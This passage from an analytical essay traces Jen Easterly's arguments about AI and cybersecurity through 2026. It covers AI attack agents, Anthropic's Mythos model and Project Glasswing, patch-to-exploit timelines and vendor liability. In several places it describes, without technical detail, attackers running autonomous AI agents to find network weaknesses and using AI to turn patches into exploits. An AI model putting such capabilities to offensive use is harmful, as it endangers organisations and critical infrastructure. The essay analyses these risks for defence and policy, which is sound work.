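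The two statements are compatible because the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were "new or novel". The attackers used software built for security professionals to test their own defenses, in which AI agents search a network for ways in. They ran it on cheap open models or illegally resold access. The best known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

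The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now. According to Martin, the agency believed that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

A national agency is in a better position than an AI company to notice a rise of this kind. Anthropic can watch its own customers but cannot see someone running an open model on a private machine. The NCSC hears from victims in many industries, but it depends on them to come forward, and it can be hard to tell from the damage whether the intruder used AI.

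On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported. This is close to the combination Easterly feared, though targeting a water company is very different from cutting off its supply. A month earlier, the NCSC still expected AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)).

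Tests of AI models suggest that attackers' tools will improve. On December 1 the NCSC reported a "significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Such a test can measure a model's abilities, but criminals may not have access to that model, and real networks have defenders who respond.

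### Does the old advice still work?

In her 2024 interview with Axios, Easterly said that better patching, secure passwords and other routine precautions were probably the best defense, whether or not the attacker used AI.

Officials gave much the same advice two years later. In September 2026 Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI cyber official, described an "exponential increase" in the use of AI by states and criminals, but he thought the measures that would have stopped past attacks would also stop those of the next 18 months (Starks 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). David Imbordino of the National Security Agency told the same conference that "AI can't outrun the basics" (CIO Dive). Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, argued that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" but had exposed decades of neglect (CyberScoop).

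Their skepticism is well founded, because the unskilled attacker in February depended on weak passwords and the agents that worried the NCSC in November on familiar flaws. But Easterly overstated the point in December 2024, when she told The Cipher Brief that installing updates, using strong passwords, recognizing phishing and turning on multifactor authentication could prevent 98 percent of cyberattacks. She attributed the figure to unnamed "research". In 2023 she had told Congress that nobody knew how many attacks there were, which makes such a precise percentage hard to believe.

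Even preventable attacks can succeed. Many organizations have had an old account or an unpatched server for years without harm, because no attacker had the time to look. An AI agent can look everywhere with very little effort, so attackers are now more likely to find even ordinary weaknesses.

Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, said in September 2026 that organizations could no longer patch every quarter and had to do it continuously, according to Starks. A bank can probably keep up with that, but a small water utility will find it much harder because it has few staff and runs equipment that it cannot easily shut down for repairs.

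## 2025 and 2026: AI as a way to repair software

Easterly thought the way to end constant patching was to reduce the number of flaws in software, and she had hoped since 2023 that AI would help. At the Vanderbilt summit that May, she suggested using it to review code and translate it into memory-safe languages. A year later, she told Axios that it could help with legacy software, old programs that are costly to repair or replace.

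CISA tried out part of this idea while Easterly was its director. An executive order from President Biden called for a trial of AI tools that find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems, and CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* describes the trial. From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA staff tested whether detection products that used AI, especially large language models, worked better than products that did not, both on federal agencies' networks and in a controlled environment. The AI products were most useful as a supplement to existing tools. In some cases analysts needed a long time to learn them and gained almost nothing, and some tools behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. The pilot covered only products available by the end of 2023, so it is weak evidence about later models.

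### "The End of Cybersecurity"

In October 2025, nine months after leaving CISA, Easterly set out her case in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Cybersecurity*. It opens with the Morris worm, a graduate student's experimental program that accidentally crippled the early internet in 1988. Easterly argued that attackers still exploit the same kinds of flaws. Volt Typhoon did, as did hackers from Russia's Federal Security Service, who in 2025 used an unpatched flaw to compromise thousands of routers and switches connected to American infrastructure. Earlier attacks also support her argument. Worms that spread through insecure Microsoft software caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars, according to an estimate in Lawfare.

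Her explanation for why the flaws last was mostly the one she gave in 2023, that buyers cannot judge how secure a product is and vendors rarely pay when it fails, but she now put more emphasis on the cost of repair. Much of the code that critical infrastructure relies on is decades old, and rewriting it securely has been too slow and expensive to make business sense. A programmer who inherits such code has to work out what it does, which other systems depend on it and what a change might break, often without help from the people who wrote it. If AI can do much of that reading and testing, repairs that were never worth the expense become worthwhile.

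Easterly thought cheaper repair needed to come with better incentives, which she wanted government, large companies and investors to create together. She thought the two would make the country much less vulnerable, though she did not promise complete safety. The security industry, which she called an "aftermarket" for insecure software, would then not have to keep its present form permanently, in her view. She also thought time was short because America's adversaries were adopting AI too. She made a similar case at a user conference held by the software company AuditBoard, and Fay's *Ex-CISA head thinks AI might fix code so fast* reported it as a claim that AI could end the cybersecurity industry.

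In January 2026 Easterly became chief executive of RSAC, which runs the RSA Conference (Security Boulevard, 2026). The conference earns its money from the security industry, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. She has little to gain from predicting that the market for security vendors will shrink, which makes the prediction somewhat more credible. But excitement about AI also helps sell tickets and exhibition space, and AI companies are potential customers.

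### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a program to secure important software with a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a general release. It gave access to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

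In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking challenges that no earlier model had solved. It also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop it.

Easterly responded with an essay calling Mythos the beginning of the end of cybersecurity as we know it. In a passage quoted in Paranj's *The Aftermarket She Diagnosed is the Aftermarket She Prescribed*, she found it telling that the model was turning up "the same categories of flaws we have seen for decades". She argued that the hard part had always come after finding a flaw, when defenders have to understand its cause, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it across complicated systems. She thought AI could make each of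 these jobs cheaper.

The results so far are much better for finding flaws than for fixing them, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until a patch is installed. By May 22, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch the flaws. In April, Resilient Cyber reported that more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. That figure came only days after the announcement and has surely fallen since.

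In June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). CISA also began using Mythos to review government code, two years after its lukewarm pilot. The model found multiple vulnerabilities in testing, but SecurityBrief US noted that nobody had disclosed how many or how serious they were.

Easterly gave her fullest account of this on May 21, in a podcast interview with Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, two former colleagues from the Biden administration. She called Mythos and a similar OpenAI model a "step change", but acknowledged that she had no direct access to them and was relying on people who did (Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software*). She expected adversaries to have such models within a year. She also expected "some significant disruption" before ransomware became, in two or three years,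 a "shocking anomaly" rather than a "multi-trillion dollar business". The multi-trillion figure is hard to believe, since known ransom payments have run at roughly a billion dollars a year. She was probably thinking of a much broader estimate of the harm from cybercrime.

She praised Anthropic and OpenAI for limiting access when no regulation required it, and thought they did so only because they believed it was right. Six months earlier she had been less trusting, saying that self-policing wasn't enough. The critic Netanel Rubin, whose argument Resilient Cyber summarizes, pointed out that Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep a valuable tool for selected partners. Anthropic could have had both motives. The restriction helps defenders only as long as attackers lack a substitute. The security company AISLE reported that all eight models it tried, including a very small one, could detect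 a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. AISLE sells a rival system and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, but its result suggests that defenders' head start was shorter than the announcement implied.

### How a patch can help an attacker

Suppose a vendor uses AI to find a flaw in a remote-access product with 1,000 customers, and nobody else knows about it. The vendor releases a patch. Half the customers install it over the first week, another 400 over the next three weeks, and the last 100 never install it. An attacker can locate the flaw by checking which lines of code the patch changed. About 230 customers are still exposed if the attacker then needs three weeks to build a working attack, compared with about 930 if AI shortens that to a day.

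Before the patch, all 1,000 customers had the flaw, but no attacker knew how to use it. Finding it therefore made customers who were slow to install the patch less safe for a while. It was still right to look for the flaw if attackers would soon have found it themselves, which becomes likely once they have models like Mythos. The vendor cannot know in advance whether attackers will soon find a flaw, but waiting gets riskier every month.

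The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in September that the time available to install a patch had shrunk to "immediately", because AI is good at working backward from a patch to an attack. He still thought the unprecedented number of patches showed that AI was helping defenders more than attackers. He expected the number of vulnerabilities to keep rising as the models improved, then fall as fewer flaws were left to find, though he did not know when.

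Fast patching also does not protect against flaws that attackers find first. According to the security firm Mandiant, the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch (Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*). This strengthens Easterly's case for having defenders search their own code with the best tools available.

### Old systems and new code

Even if AI eventually favors defenders, they may have a bad few years first. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, thought AI would probably favor defense eventually, especially for phones, browsers and big internet services, which are easy to patch. They were less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems, and warned that there could be "a few years of constant hacks". Security Boulevard's *The Treatment Was Successful. Unfortunately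 the Patient Died* (2026) similarly accepts that Easterly may be right about the eventual outcome but raises concerns about the transition.

She largely agrees, as her remark about disruption shows. The disagreement is over how long the disruption will last, and two or three years looks optimistic. Resilient Cyber estimates that large companies fix about 10 percent of their known vulnerabilities each month. At that rate, a company needs nearly seven months to halve its backlog even if nobody finds new flaws, and AI is now finding thousands of them. A small water utility will probably be slower. It can reduce the danger by disconnecting vulnerable equipment from the internet or restricting who can reach it, but neither measure fixes the flaw.

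AI could also add new flaws while it removes old ones. BaxBench, a test from ETH Zurich, asked models to write server-side code for web applications. Even for the best model, 62 percent of the solutions did not work or contained a vulnerability, and about half of the working ones were open to attack, according to Resilient Cyber's *Claude Code Security*. Those models were much weaker than today's. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier still considers it an open question how good AI will get at writing secure code. He notes that models learned from huge amounts of bad code, but that AI that finds vulnerabilities can help train AI to avoid them.

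Easterly favors translating programs into safer languages. This would prevent most memory errors, but it would not stop a program from giving the wrong person access to a file. A translated program can also differ from the original in a small way that another system depends on. A company therefore still has to test the new version thoroughly, although AI makes the testing cheaper.

Paranj, a programmer, makes the more basic complaint that Glasswing only speeds up the aftermarket Easterly wants to end, because it still finds and patches flaws instead of preventing them. Paranj proposes that people write down rules software must satisfy, such as never leaving a private database open to the public, and that ordinary programs block any change that breaks them.

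This is a good criticism of Glasswing but unfair to Easterly. Since 2023 she has promoted memory-safe languages, which prevent flaws in this way. She also wrote in her essay on Mythos that AI must "move security to the point of creation" and not merely clean up old code. Paranj concedes that people are bad at writing such rules, which is one reason companies have so few of them.

AI may also be able to help prevent flaws. Paranj suggests turning each flaw a model finds into a rule, once a person has reviewed it, so that an ordinary program blocks the same mistake from then on. This would bring Glasswing closer to what Easterly wants, though a rule blocks only the kind of flaw it describes.

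### Attacks that need no software flaw

Many attackers get in without exploiting any flaw in the code. DarkSide entered Colonial Pipeline with a stolen password, and the unskilled attacker of February 2026 reportedly did much the same. Paranj cites a British law firm that was fined £60,000 after a ransomware attack. It had no firewall or multifactor authentication and had left an unused account active for years. Security Boulevard reported that even CISA had to deal with a similar exposure in May 2026, after a contractor's public code repository had revealed some of the agency's passwords for about six months. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, called Mythos impressive but complained that the industry was forgetting how organizations actually get compromised.

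Easterly can partly answer this, because she counts safe default settings as part of software quality, and they could have protected both Colonial and the law firm. But AI that repairs code does not set those defaults, and it cannot stop an employee from believing a cloned voice on the phone. Her forecast for ransomware is therefore the weakest part of her case. Criminals who can no longer exploit flaws will put more effort into tricking people, which AI makes easier.

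### Will vendors do the repairs?

Cheaper repairs change a vendor's decision only if the price falls below what the vendor itself expects to lose from the flaw. Suppose a flaw will cost customers $50 million, but the vendor expects to lose only $2 million, mostly in reputation. The vendor won't pay $10 million for a proper repair. If AI cuts the price to $1 million, the vendor will make the repair without any new law. At $3 million it still won't, although the repair would save its customers far more than that. Legal liability would change this by making the vendor pay for more of the harm.

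Easterly told Sullivan and Finer that software is a "credence good", a product whose quality buyers cannot easily judge, and that a liability regime could make the most difference. She also wanted big customers to use their purchasing power, and cited an open letter in which JPMorgan's security chief asked suppliers to put secure design ahead of new features. AI might strengthen that pressure, since a bank with a good model could test a product before buying it. A small hospital probably could not, and it also has less bargaining power.

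Open-source software is a harder case because it often has no vendor to sue. Companies build their products on free code that volunteers maintain, and a volunteer who receives hundreds of AI-generated bug reports may not have time to deal with them. Easterly thought the government should help and the AI laboratories should contribute money, and she proposed a billion-dollar public-interest fund. Alan Shimel of Security Boulevard replied that the various efforts should coordinate before anyone raised another billion dollars. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also calls for public funding for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and for Congress to require or strongly encourage thorough checks of government and civilian networks.

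### The "limited window" letter

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," says their letter, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Easterly had used the same image of a window in *Foreign Affairs* ten months earlier. She did not sign the letter personally, since it lists only organizations. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counts nearly 130 signers and names ten. Easterly's company, RSAC, is not among those ten but may still have signed.

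The warning soon proved sound, as British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that fall. Many of the signers sell AI models or security products, and the letter calls for wider use of both. In return, OpenAI promised subsidized access to its cybersecurity models for public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. The letter asks every organization to demand more security from what it buys, builds and deploys, but does not mention making vendors liable for insecure products.
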